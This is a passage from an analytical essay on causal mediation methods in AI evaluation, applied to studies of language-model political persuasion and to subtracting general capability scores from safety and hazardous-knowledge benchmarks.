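Even a full record of post-training would not generally give the natural direct effect. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, cite a proof that the usual methods fail when there are common causes of this kind, measured or not, unless the analyst makes further assumptions. The calculation needs the large model with its own heavy post-training, but with the completions of a small model whose post-training was different. Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2026), in *Natural direct effects of vaccines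 and post-vaccination behaviour*, face the same difficulty when vaccination changes how readily people seek medical care. One option they list is to treat the variable causing the difficulty and the mediator as a joint mediator. Here that would mean asking how much of the effect passes through post-training and competence together.

Formally, the last assumption is that, given the recorded variables, whether the small model would complete a request is independent of how persuasive the large model's message would be. Statisticians call this cross-world independence because it relates two situations that can't both happen. Ding and VanderWeele point out that no experiment can guarantee it, even one that randomises both the cause and the mediator. Naimi (2014) reviews the resulting dispute over how to interpret natural effects.

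### Why the "proportion mediated" misleads

Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis by the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the worked example this is 4.5/5.5, or 82%. With Pearl's version of the indirect effect it is 3.6/5.5, or 65%. The percentages differ only because the first includes the 0.9 points of interaction in the indirect effect and the second does not.

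Neither percentage measures how much of the danger a safeguard would remove. Ruining every message removes 100% of the large model's advantage, and ensuring that every message is completed removes 64% of it, since 2 of the 5.5 points remain. Kaufman and colleagues make the same point about disease. If half of an effect passes through a mediator, blocking the mediator would not necessarily prevent half the cases. They also show that the percentage can be wrong even without any interaction if researchers calculate it from ratios of risks instead of differences. In one population they constructed, the mediator carries 32.8% of the effect, but a common formula based on ratios gives 22.8%.

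The proportion mediated becomes meaningless when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the large model still completes 95% of its messages but adds so many caveats that each completed message moves opinion by only 5 points. It then moves opinion by 4.75 points on average, so the total effect is 0.75. The natural direct effect is 0.50 × 5 − 4 = −1.5 and the natural indirect effect is 2.25, so the proportion mediated is 300%. If each completed message moved opinion by 4 points instead, the total effect would be −0.2 and the proportion mediated would be −900%.

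Opposing effects are fairly common outside AI. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents some by preventing pregnancies. Gonçalves and colleagues give invented figures for a vaccine that makes people less cautious. The vaccine cuts the risk of disease from 28% to 19%, but would cut it to 16% if people stayed as cautious as they were without it.

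*manymome*, which describes a statistical software package, reports that the package calculates the proportion only when all the effects have the same sign. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, says that the proportion is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 participants, and that it can be large even when the effects are too small to matter. Sample size is a particular concern for AI, where a study of scale may cover only a dozen or so models. Reporting the effects themselves, in points, avoids most of these problems.

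### Fixing competence by experiment

An evaluator who can set competence needs fewer assumptions. Suppose editors repair every failed message to the minimum standard of a completed one, and readers then see a message from one model or the other at random. The difference between the models is the controlled direct effect with the task completed. Pearl notes that experiments that randomise both the cause and the mediator can estimate this effect. The estimate does not require the assumption of cross-world independence, and it does not matter why one model was initially more competent than the other.

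The repairs would expose both of the hidden problems described above, even if nobody had thought of obscurity or post-training in advance. With obscure issues, the small model's repaired messages would move opinion by 12.2 points, just like the large model's, and the experiment would correctly find a difference of 0. With uneven post-training, the repaired messages would bring the small model's average down to 7, and the experiment would find a difference of 3.

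The measured direct effect depends on how the messages are repaired, which is a weakness of this method. Lok quotes a medical example of the problem, in which there are many ways to give someone a body mass index of 25 and each may affect health differently. If the editors are skilled writers, the small model's repaired messages might move opinion by 10 points instead of the 8 it achieves unaided. Its average would then be 9, and the measured direct effect would shrink from 2 to 1. A minimal repair, such as removing garbled sentences, comes closer to changing only completion. Asking the model again until it succeeds avoids the need for editors, but it produces no message to compare on requests that the model can't complete.

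Holding competence fixed also answers a narrower question than estimating the natural effects does. Robins and Greenland show that when the cause and the mediator interact, even an experiment that randomises both can't separate direct from indirect effects. The experiment can still measure how much of the harm controlling the mediator could prevent, which may well be the more useful number for a safety team choosing between safeguards.

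### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Often nobody has run such an experiment, so the analyst has only the observed messages. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser stress that randomising the models does not rule out a hidden common cause of competence and persuasion. They therefore recommend adding a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much the conclusion would change if an assumption failed by a given amount. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto proposed one in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) for the kind of linear models that Baron and Kenny's followers use.

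Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, describe a simple version for a hidden factor that is either present or absent and has the same effect in both groups:

bias = effect of the hidden factor on the outcome × difference in how common it is between the groups

The formula shows how obscure issues bias the comparison of completed messages. Obscurity adds 4.2 points, and 47% of the large model's completed messages are about obscure issues, compared with none of the small model's. The bias is therefore 4.2 × 0.47, or about 2 points, which accounts for the whole apparent gap between the models.

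An analyst who hasn't thought of obscurity can use the formula in reverse. To explain away a gap of 2 points, a factor that adds 4 points would have to be 50 percentage points more common among the large model's completed messages, and a factor that adds 2.5 points would have to be 80 percentage points more common. A factor that adds less than 2 points could not explain it away. The analyst can then ask people who know the models and the issues whether such a factor is plausible.

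Ding and VanderWeele's method measures effects as ratios and does not assume that the hidden factor has the same effect in both groups. It uses two numbers. One is how many times larger the factor makes the outcome under the new condition when the mediator is held fixed. The other is how many times more common the factor is under the new condition than under the old one, among cases with the same mediator value. In a study of a genetic variant and lung cancer, with smoking as the mediator, the estimated direct effect multiplied the risk by 1.72. For a hidden factor to account for all of that effect, both numbers would have to exceed 1.72 and the larger one would have to exceed 2.83. In the worked example, the natural direct effect raises persuasion from 4 to 5, a ratio of 1.25. A much weaker hidden factor could account for this effect, because both numbers would only have to exceed 1.25 and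 the larger one 1.81.

Analysts who don't want to guess at a hidden factor can instead calculate bounds, the smallest and largest effects compatible with the data. These bounds are often wide. Richardson and colleagues invent a study of 2,000 HIV patients in which those who took a drug were 48 percentage points less likely to die. Without assumptions about who chose to take it, the drug's true effect could be anything from a 70-point reduction in the risk of death to a 30-point increase.

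Suppose the large language model completes every request that the small one does, and each of its completed messages moves opinion by 5 to 15 points. Its messages on the requests that the small model also completed could then average anywhere from 5.5 to 14.5 points without changing its overall average of 10. The natural direct effect would lie between −1.25 and 3.25, so we could not tell from these data alone whether the large model's writing is more persuasive.

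## Persuasion studies and the adjustment for task completion

The invented example of two models writing political messages has a real counterpart in a 2024 experiment, where the advantage of larger models vanished after adjusting for task completion. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the experiment in April and May of that year, released a preprint in June and published a revised version the following March. Hackenburg also led two later sets of experiments that used conversations instead of messages. These controlled for different factors, once by training the models alike and once by slowing the AI down.

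### The 2024 experiment

The researchers had 24 language models write persuasive messages of about 200 words on ten political positions, such as abolishing the electoral college or requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid. Each model wrote three messages per position, for a total of 720. Twenty-two of the models were open and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models at the time. Their developers had not disclosed their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Larger guesses gave similar results.

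The survey software randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to one of the positions and to a message from a model, a message from a human, or no message. Everyone rated their agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100. A model's persuasive effect is the average rating among people who read its messages minus the average among people who read no message.

The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports that a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Each increase in parameter count by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm) was associated with a further 1.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87). At that rate, doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points and a tenfold increase adds 2.9. The gain from 1 billion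 to 10 billion parameters is therefore the same as the gain from 10 billion to 100 billion, which takes ten times as many extra parameters. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers.

### The task-completion score

To find out why size helped, the researchers measured six features of the messages. Five were length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and the proportions of moral and emotional words, which are all features of style. The sixth was task completion, the score from 0 to 3 for being legible, on topic and on the assigned side. Two researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4 matched the human judgements 96% of the time, but only 91.5% on whether a message took the assigned side. It then scored the full set.

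Only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was, and the relationship looked like a threshold. The researchers estimated that models averaging two points or fewer on task completion persuaded nobody, and that persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. Task completion remained a significant predictor in the adjusted analysis, but model size did not.

We would expect this result if larger models were more persuasive because they completed the task more often. The adjustment would then be overcontrol for anyone deciding whether to release a model. But the evidence for mediation is fairly weak. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis, or publicly committed to it before collecting the data. They randomised which message people read, but they could not randomise a model's size or its score, so an unrecorded cause might explain the pattern.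 The score may also stand in for some other ability that improves alongside task completion, such as constructing a sound argument. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the inference "should be held lightly".

One comparison supports the mediation reading without any regression. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed to be more than forty times larger. Qwen must have completed most of its messages, because models that scored low on task completion persuaded nobody. The study could have missed a modest difference between the two models, but extra size seems to have added little once a model could reliably produce a usable message.

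### From preprint to journal

The claims were more cautious in the journal version than in the preprint, although the main numbers stayed the same. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a "log scaling law" and wrote that model size appeared to increase persuasiveness only to the extent that it improved task completion. They concluded that for static messages there was "an imminent ceiling" on the returns to size. In the journal version, they dropped the scaling law from the title, described task completion as a potential mediator, and wrote that "we may soon reach an effective ceiling". In both versions, they advised readers to treat the mediation interpretation as tentative.

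The journal version also adds an analysis of whether persuasiveness levels off as models grow. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so persuasiveness would keep rising as developers multiplied the size of their models. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared five curves. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. According to this curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive.

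A power law, which never levels off, implied a gain of perhaps as much as 5 points from the same extrapolation. The existing data barely separate these curves. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. The log-logistic curve's advantage was clearer on a stricter statistical measure of fit. But the curves differ most at the untested model sizes that the forecast is meant to cover.

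### Does a ceiling follow?

The task-completion argument for a ceiling on persuasiveness is that larger models are more persuasive because they complete the task more reliably. The best models already get the maximum completion score of three out of three, so future models would gain little from being larger.

Even if task completion is a true mediator, the conclusion follows only if task completion has no room left to improve and model size doesn't affect persuasion in any other way, including ways that emerge only in more capable models.

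The best models had certainly reached the maximum task completion score. But even a weak argument earns the full three points if it is legible, stays on topic and supports the required side. A full score therefore shows that basic failures have stopped, not that the writing can't get any better.

The assumption that there is no other route is much harder to defend, because the experiment's design blocked several routes, and regression cannot detect a route that was blocked. Every prompt asked for a message of about 200 words, so the models had little opportunity to persuade by supplying more material. Readers could not reply, so skill at answering objections could not matter. The models also had no information about their readers and no special training in persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), lists interaction, prompting and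 personalisation alongside model scale as influences on persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues recognised these limits. They expected their results to hold for things like emails, pamphlets and social media posts, and suggested that larger models might have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text could not reveal. They estimated the ceiling at about 12 points and noted that it could be higher for models with persuasion training. The case for a ceiling is reasonable for short, fixed messages from ordinary models, but a forecast about AI persuasion in general would need evidence from settings where models can persuade in other ways.

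### Conversations, with post-training held constant

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments in which British adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to change their minds. The experiments had 76,977 participants but only 42,357 separate people, because many took part more than once. They talked to 19 models about 707 issues, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

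Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.60 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, reported that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger experiments suggest that conversation is more persuasive than a written message, at least with those two models and on British issues.

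The researchers measured scale by the amount of computation used in a model's pretraining, the long stage of training before any fine-tuning. They then estimated how much persuasion increases when this computation increases tenfold.

| Models compared | Extra points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with the same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
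| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

For the middle row, the researchers fine-tuned every open model on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. This controls for competence by design, but unlike adjusting for task completion, it equalises the models' training rather than their resulting competence. If a larger model learns to write more coherently from the same conversations, that improvement still counts towards the effect of scale. The uniform training therefore removes post-training quality as a confounder but still allows scale to affect persuasion through competence.

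The 2024 experiment had this protection too. Its slope of 1.26 was already a fairly clean estimate of the effect of size, and the adjustment for task completion went further by subtracting the part of that effect that comes through competence. Neither estimate is perfectly clean. The open models in the 2025 experiments came from the Qwen and Llama families, which had different pretraining data, and richer fine-tuning might have brought out more or less of the larger models' advantage.

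Models with their developers' own post-training lack this protection. Companies keep their methods secret and change them between releases, so a larger model may also have had post-training that was better overall or that happened to suit persuasion less well. The researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that apparently differed only in post-training. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. By their fitted line, a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.19 points.

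A difference of that size can easily hide the effect of scale. GPT-4.5 took about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o, by the estimates the researchers used. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, it should have been about 1.4 points more persuasive. But it moved opinion by 10.51 points, less than the 11.76 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. A post-training advantage of about 2.6 points for GPT-4o would account for the reversal, and the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that such an advantage is quite possible. Uneven post-training might therefore lead an analyst who looked only at the commercial models to conclude wrongly that scale had stopped mattering.

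Another possibility is that scale matters less at the frontier. The difference between the two groups' slopes is statistically significant, but the interval for the commercial models includes zero and just includes 1.83, so these data cannot settle the question.

Inexpensive training can also make a model more persuasive without increasing its size. In the preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, a program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who monitored only model size would have missed this gain.

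### Information density as a mediator

If all the models write coherently, something else must explain why some persuade better. The researchers' main candidate is information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, including instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and simply to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective prompt, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the instruction simply to be persuasive. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

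Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in opinion change information density could explain across experimental conditions, each a particular combination of model, post-training, prompt and personalisation. They used machine learning to predict the average number of claims in each condition, then used those predictions to predict opinion change. They compared the result with an upper limit, the best prediction of opinion change they could make directly from the conditions. By this measure, information density explained 44% of the variation across all conditions and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

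These percentages describe how closely claims and persuasion rise and fall together across conditions. They do not show that 44% of the persuasive effect passes through information, because the researchers randomised the prompts but not the claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model write more or sound more confident, and any of these changes could account for some of the persuasion.

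The number of claims seems to matter more for persuasion than their accuracy. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. However, inaccuracy itself does not seem to make claims more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Controlling for that number is appropriate here because the question is whether a false claim persuades better than a true one.

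Results from newer models cast some doubt on information density as a general explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side of the issue by 20.4 percentage points with the plain prompt, but by only 11.0 with the information prompt. The effect also fell for GPT-4.1, from 17.1 to 12.7 points, but rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 17.4 to 20.3.

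Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate each conversation for ten persuasive strategies. The use of sources, evidence and numbers was almost unrelated to how far people changed their minds, whereas calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, were strongly related to it. These ratings are weak evidence about causes, because a chatbot may propose a petition only after the person has started to agree. They also measure how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. But because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the results for the two GPT models do show that asking for more evidence can backfire. Information density is a well-supported mediator of persuasion for the models in the 2025 experiments, but it may not be one for every later model.

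### An AI restricted to human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, analysing 18,978 written conversations. The humans included ordinary people, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more persuasive than every human group.

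The researchers then tried to close the gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also added a restricted AI, which had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
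|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This experiment controls output capacity, meaning how much a persuader can write in a given time. In 2024 the researchers had to rely on whatever differences in task completion they found. Here they set the speed and length of the AI's messages and randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow version. The 4.2-point difference between the versions is therefore good evidence that output capacity causes much of the AI's persuasiveness. The tie with the debaters is a controlled direct effect, the gap that remains when both sides have a human's output capacity. Nobody can measure the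 gap at the AI's capacity, because no debater can write 294 words in under a second.

Other results suggest that information is at least part of the reason. The restriction cut fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. It lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each, but ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by only 6.8. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the same pattern as with task completion in 2024. But it would be odd to conclude that the AI is no more persuasive than a debater, since it won by making more claims.

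The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation either. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 but only tied with them. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else about their conversations compensated for their making fewer.

The restriction may also have done more than limit how much the AI could write. Chen and colleagues warn that forbidding a model to use facts could degrade its performance in general, and the same might be true of forcing it to be brief. The researchers chose the AI's information prompt because it worked well in earlier conversations, where models could write at length. A different prompt might suit 55-word messages better. If so, an AI well adapted to short messages would beat the coached debaters even at human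 speed. On the other hand, the restricted AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, which gave the AI more opportunities to make its case.

### Why the tie does not measure the risk

An organisation that uses AI to sway voters has no reason to slow it down to 92 seconds per reply. It would use the AI's speed and volume, so the relevant comparison with coached debaters is the unrestricted one, which the AI wins by 4.1 points. The tie in the restricted comparison would measure risk only where something limits the AI's output, such as a platform that caps the length and frequency of messages.

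Even with such a cap, the AI would move opinion by nearly ten points (4.2 fewer than the unrestricted AI's 14 or so), about the same as a world-class debater after coaching. Few debaters are that good, but an operator could run the restricted AI in thousands of conversations at once. The experiment measured persuasion per conversation, and the cap would not limit the number of conversations.

The unrestricted result also measures risk incompletely. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The participants were also paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and an AI may struggle to hold uninterested voters' attention for that long. However, the AI's advantage extended beyond stated opinions. In a separate experiment, people could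 donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

### What remains of the 2024 result

The later experiments measured something different from the 2024 one, so they do not simply refute it. They do not show that short, fixed messages from ordinary models become much more persuasive as the models grow. If anything, the fixed messages in the 2025 experiments are consistent with a levelling off, since GPT-4.5's moved opinion by only 0.8 points more than GPT-4o's. That comparison is rough, because the two messages came from separate experiments and the models had different post-training.

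Persuasiveness also rose slowly with scale in both the 2024 and 2025 studies, by 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters in 2024 and by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute among the open models in 2025. These measures of scale differ, but they rise in proportion if the amount of training data stays the same. The 2024 sample also included much smaller models, which often failed to write a usable message. Larger models failed less often, which probably made the 2024 slope steeper.

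The later work undermines the inference from a perfect task-completion score to a general ceiling on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training in the 2025 experiments moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with the ceiling of about 12 in 2024. The samples and issues differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gain came through conversation, post-training and prompting, which the earlier experiment had excluded or held constant.

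The mediator that matters can also change as models improve. Among 2024 models, the ability to write a usable message separated good persuaders from bad ones. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for the number of claims. A forecaster who tracked only task completion would have seen it reach its maximum in 2024 and expected persuasion to stop improving.

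## Removing a general capability score from benchmark results

The persuasion researchers adjusted for narrow things, such as whether a model could write a usable message. Removing a general capability score is a much more drastic adjustment. It works well for identifying claimed safety progress that comes only from models becoming more capable, but it can hide a real increase in danger when the benchmark measures a dangerous capability.

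### Building the score

One way to build the score is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark results that varies most from model to model. In 2024, *Safetywashing* applied it to 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The researchers first put every benchmark on a common scale, so that a model one standard deviation above average got +1. They then calculated each model's score as the weighted sum of its twelve results, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If the weights were all equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored lowest, at −7.56.

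This first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. That may sound like the discovery of a general intelligence, but it follows almost directly from the fact that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between two of the capability benchmarks was 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component's share would be

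(1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 = 70%

whatever the reason for the correlations.

Principal component analysis needs a result for every model on every benchmark, and few such tables exist. Evaluators drop benchmarks that have become too easy, so old and new models often have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this with a method similar to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Their equation predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

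score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* determines how quickly scores rise as capability approaches the difficulty.

A computer adjusts the capabilities and difficulties until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with a different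 scale, on data that Epoch AI keeps up to date.

The equation assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It predicts well where there is plenty of data, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

### What the residual measures

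Suppose an invented hacking test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. Three successive models from one company take it.

| Model | General capability | Predicted hacking score | Actual hacking score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1.6 | 23% | 30% | +7 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Newest | 2.4 | 77% | 70% | −7 |

The newest model breaks into more than twice as many systems as the oldest, but its residual is 14 points lower. The residual compares a model's score with the score expected of other models with the same general capability. The newest model is the best hacker of the three, even though it is worse at hacking than its other results would suggest. The same distinction between absolute and relative performance applies to any hacking measure set against general capability, such as Epoch's cyber index.

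Residuals from an ordinary linear regression of danger scores on the capability score have exactly zero correlation with the capability score, whatever the data. A chart of "capability-adjusted danger" against capability would therefore have a flat trend line even if every new model were extremely dangerous.

The result also depends on which benchmarks went into the general capability score. Epoch's data include SWE-bench Verified and Aider polyglot, which both test programming. Programming is part of hacking, so removing the ECI from a hacking score also removes some of the skill that score is meant to measure.

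### The case for removal

*Safetywashing* is named after the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a benchmark labeled "safety", and announce progress in safety. To find which benchmarks allow this, the researchers ranked the models by general capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (a Spearman correlation).

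MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for the ETHICS benchmark, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. For comparison, the researchers cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to test the same thing. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability and the computing power used in training.

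These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures have little bearing on current ones, but the reasoning still holds. If a new model is both larger and trained with a new safety method, its improvement on MT-Bench does not show that the method worked, because general capability is a confounder. The company should show that its model does better than others of similar capability.

In one case the researchers could remove capability without regression. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true. Evaluators often use it to judge calibration, meaning whether a model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy. The score is the sum of two terms, one for calibration error and one that shrinks as accuracy rises. A measure based on the calibration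 term alone had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. Because the two terms can be separated exactly, this measure has a clear meaning, which a regression residual is not guaranteed to have. The researchers recommend designing benchmarks this way instead of relying on analysts to adjust the results afterwards.

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be a useful measure of safety. A model that understands requests better will make fewer dangerous mistakes, and *Safetywashing* accepts that capable systems cause fewer random accidents. It recommends leaving such problems to ordinary progress and working on those that will persist. That is good advice about where to spend research money, but it isn't a reason to subtract capability when deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to use.

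### Hazardous knowledge also tracks capability

The same paper contains a result that would disappear if the general capability score were removed. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. *Safetywashing* reversed the benchmark's scoring so that more hazardous knowledge means a lower score, so a strongly negative correlation with general capability means that more capable models have more hazardous knowledge.

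| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute | Variation left after removing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −91.1% | 23% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% | 34% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% | 26% |

The last column is one minus the square of the first correlation and refers to variation in the models' rankings. All three subjects correlate with capability more strongly than MT-Bench does. An analyst who applied the rule "if it correlates with capability, subtract capability" would discard about three quarters of the differences in biological and cybersecurity knowledge, including all of the upward trend. The researchers instead concluded that the potential for weaponisation "increases significantly" as models become more capable overall.

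They were right to treat the two cases differently. They objected to MT-Bench because a developer could claim credit for safety by doing what it would have done anyway. With WMDP, the same work makes the safety score worse, so nobody can use the correlation to look good. The question also changes from whether a safety method deserves credit to whether a model knows dangerous things.

The knowledge that the capability score measures also overlaps with hazardous knowledge. Its twelve benchmarks include MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. A model that knows a lot about biology will almost certainly know something about its dangerous parts, unless someone has deliberately removed that knowledge. WMDP is useful for checking whether such a removal has worked, but an analyst should also check general capability to make sure that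 the developer hasn't made the model worse at everything.

None of this shows how much harm the knowledge would enable. A model can answer questions about viruses and still be of little help in a laboratory, as the trial with 153 participants suggested. That is a reason to use a better test of danger, because subtracting general capability from the scores doesn't fix a weak test.

### What the general factor might be

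How we interpret a residual depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them.

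In a deep world, general ability is a cause of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and a developer can't raise one without the other unless it suppresses hacking afterwards. Adjusting for the general factor would then be overcontrol in a study of scale. In a contingent world, the factor mostly reflects how much developers have invested across the board. Hacking skill might rise because they trained models on security problems while also training them on chemistry and translation. They could drop the security training and keep the rest, so a company's residual on a hacking test would be evidence about its choices.

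Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent view. The first component of the data behind the ECI accounts for about half the variance, and nearly all the rest looks like noise, except for a second component of borderline statistical significance. This second component gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness", while GPT-5 was among the lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, where the model works through a task by itself, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The residuals that Ho and colleagues examined show a similar pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench,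 which involves images.

A second component also makes it harder to tell whether a result is specific to hacking. If a company's models do better on a hacking test than their general capability score predicts, they may be especially good at hacking, or they may just be good at using a computer unsupervised, which the first component captures poorly.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Psychologists developed factor analysis for people, who don't differ in size by a factor of a hundred, as language models can. Kearns therefore fits a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores. If this account is right, adjusting for the general factor in a study of scale nearly holds size constant, so the study can reveal little about the effect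 of size.

### Adjusting for release date

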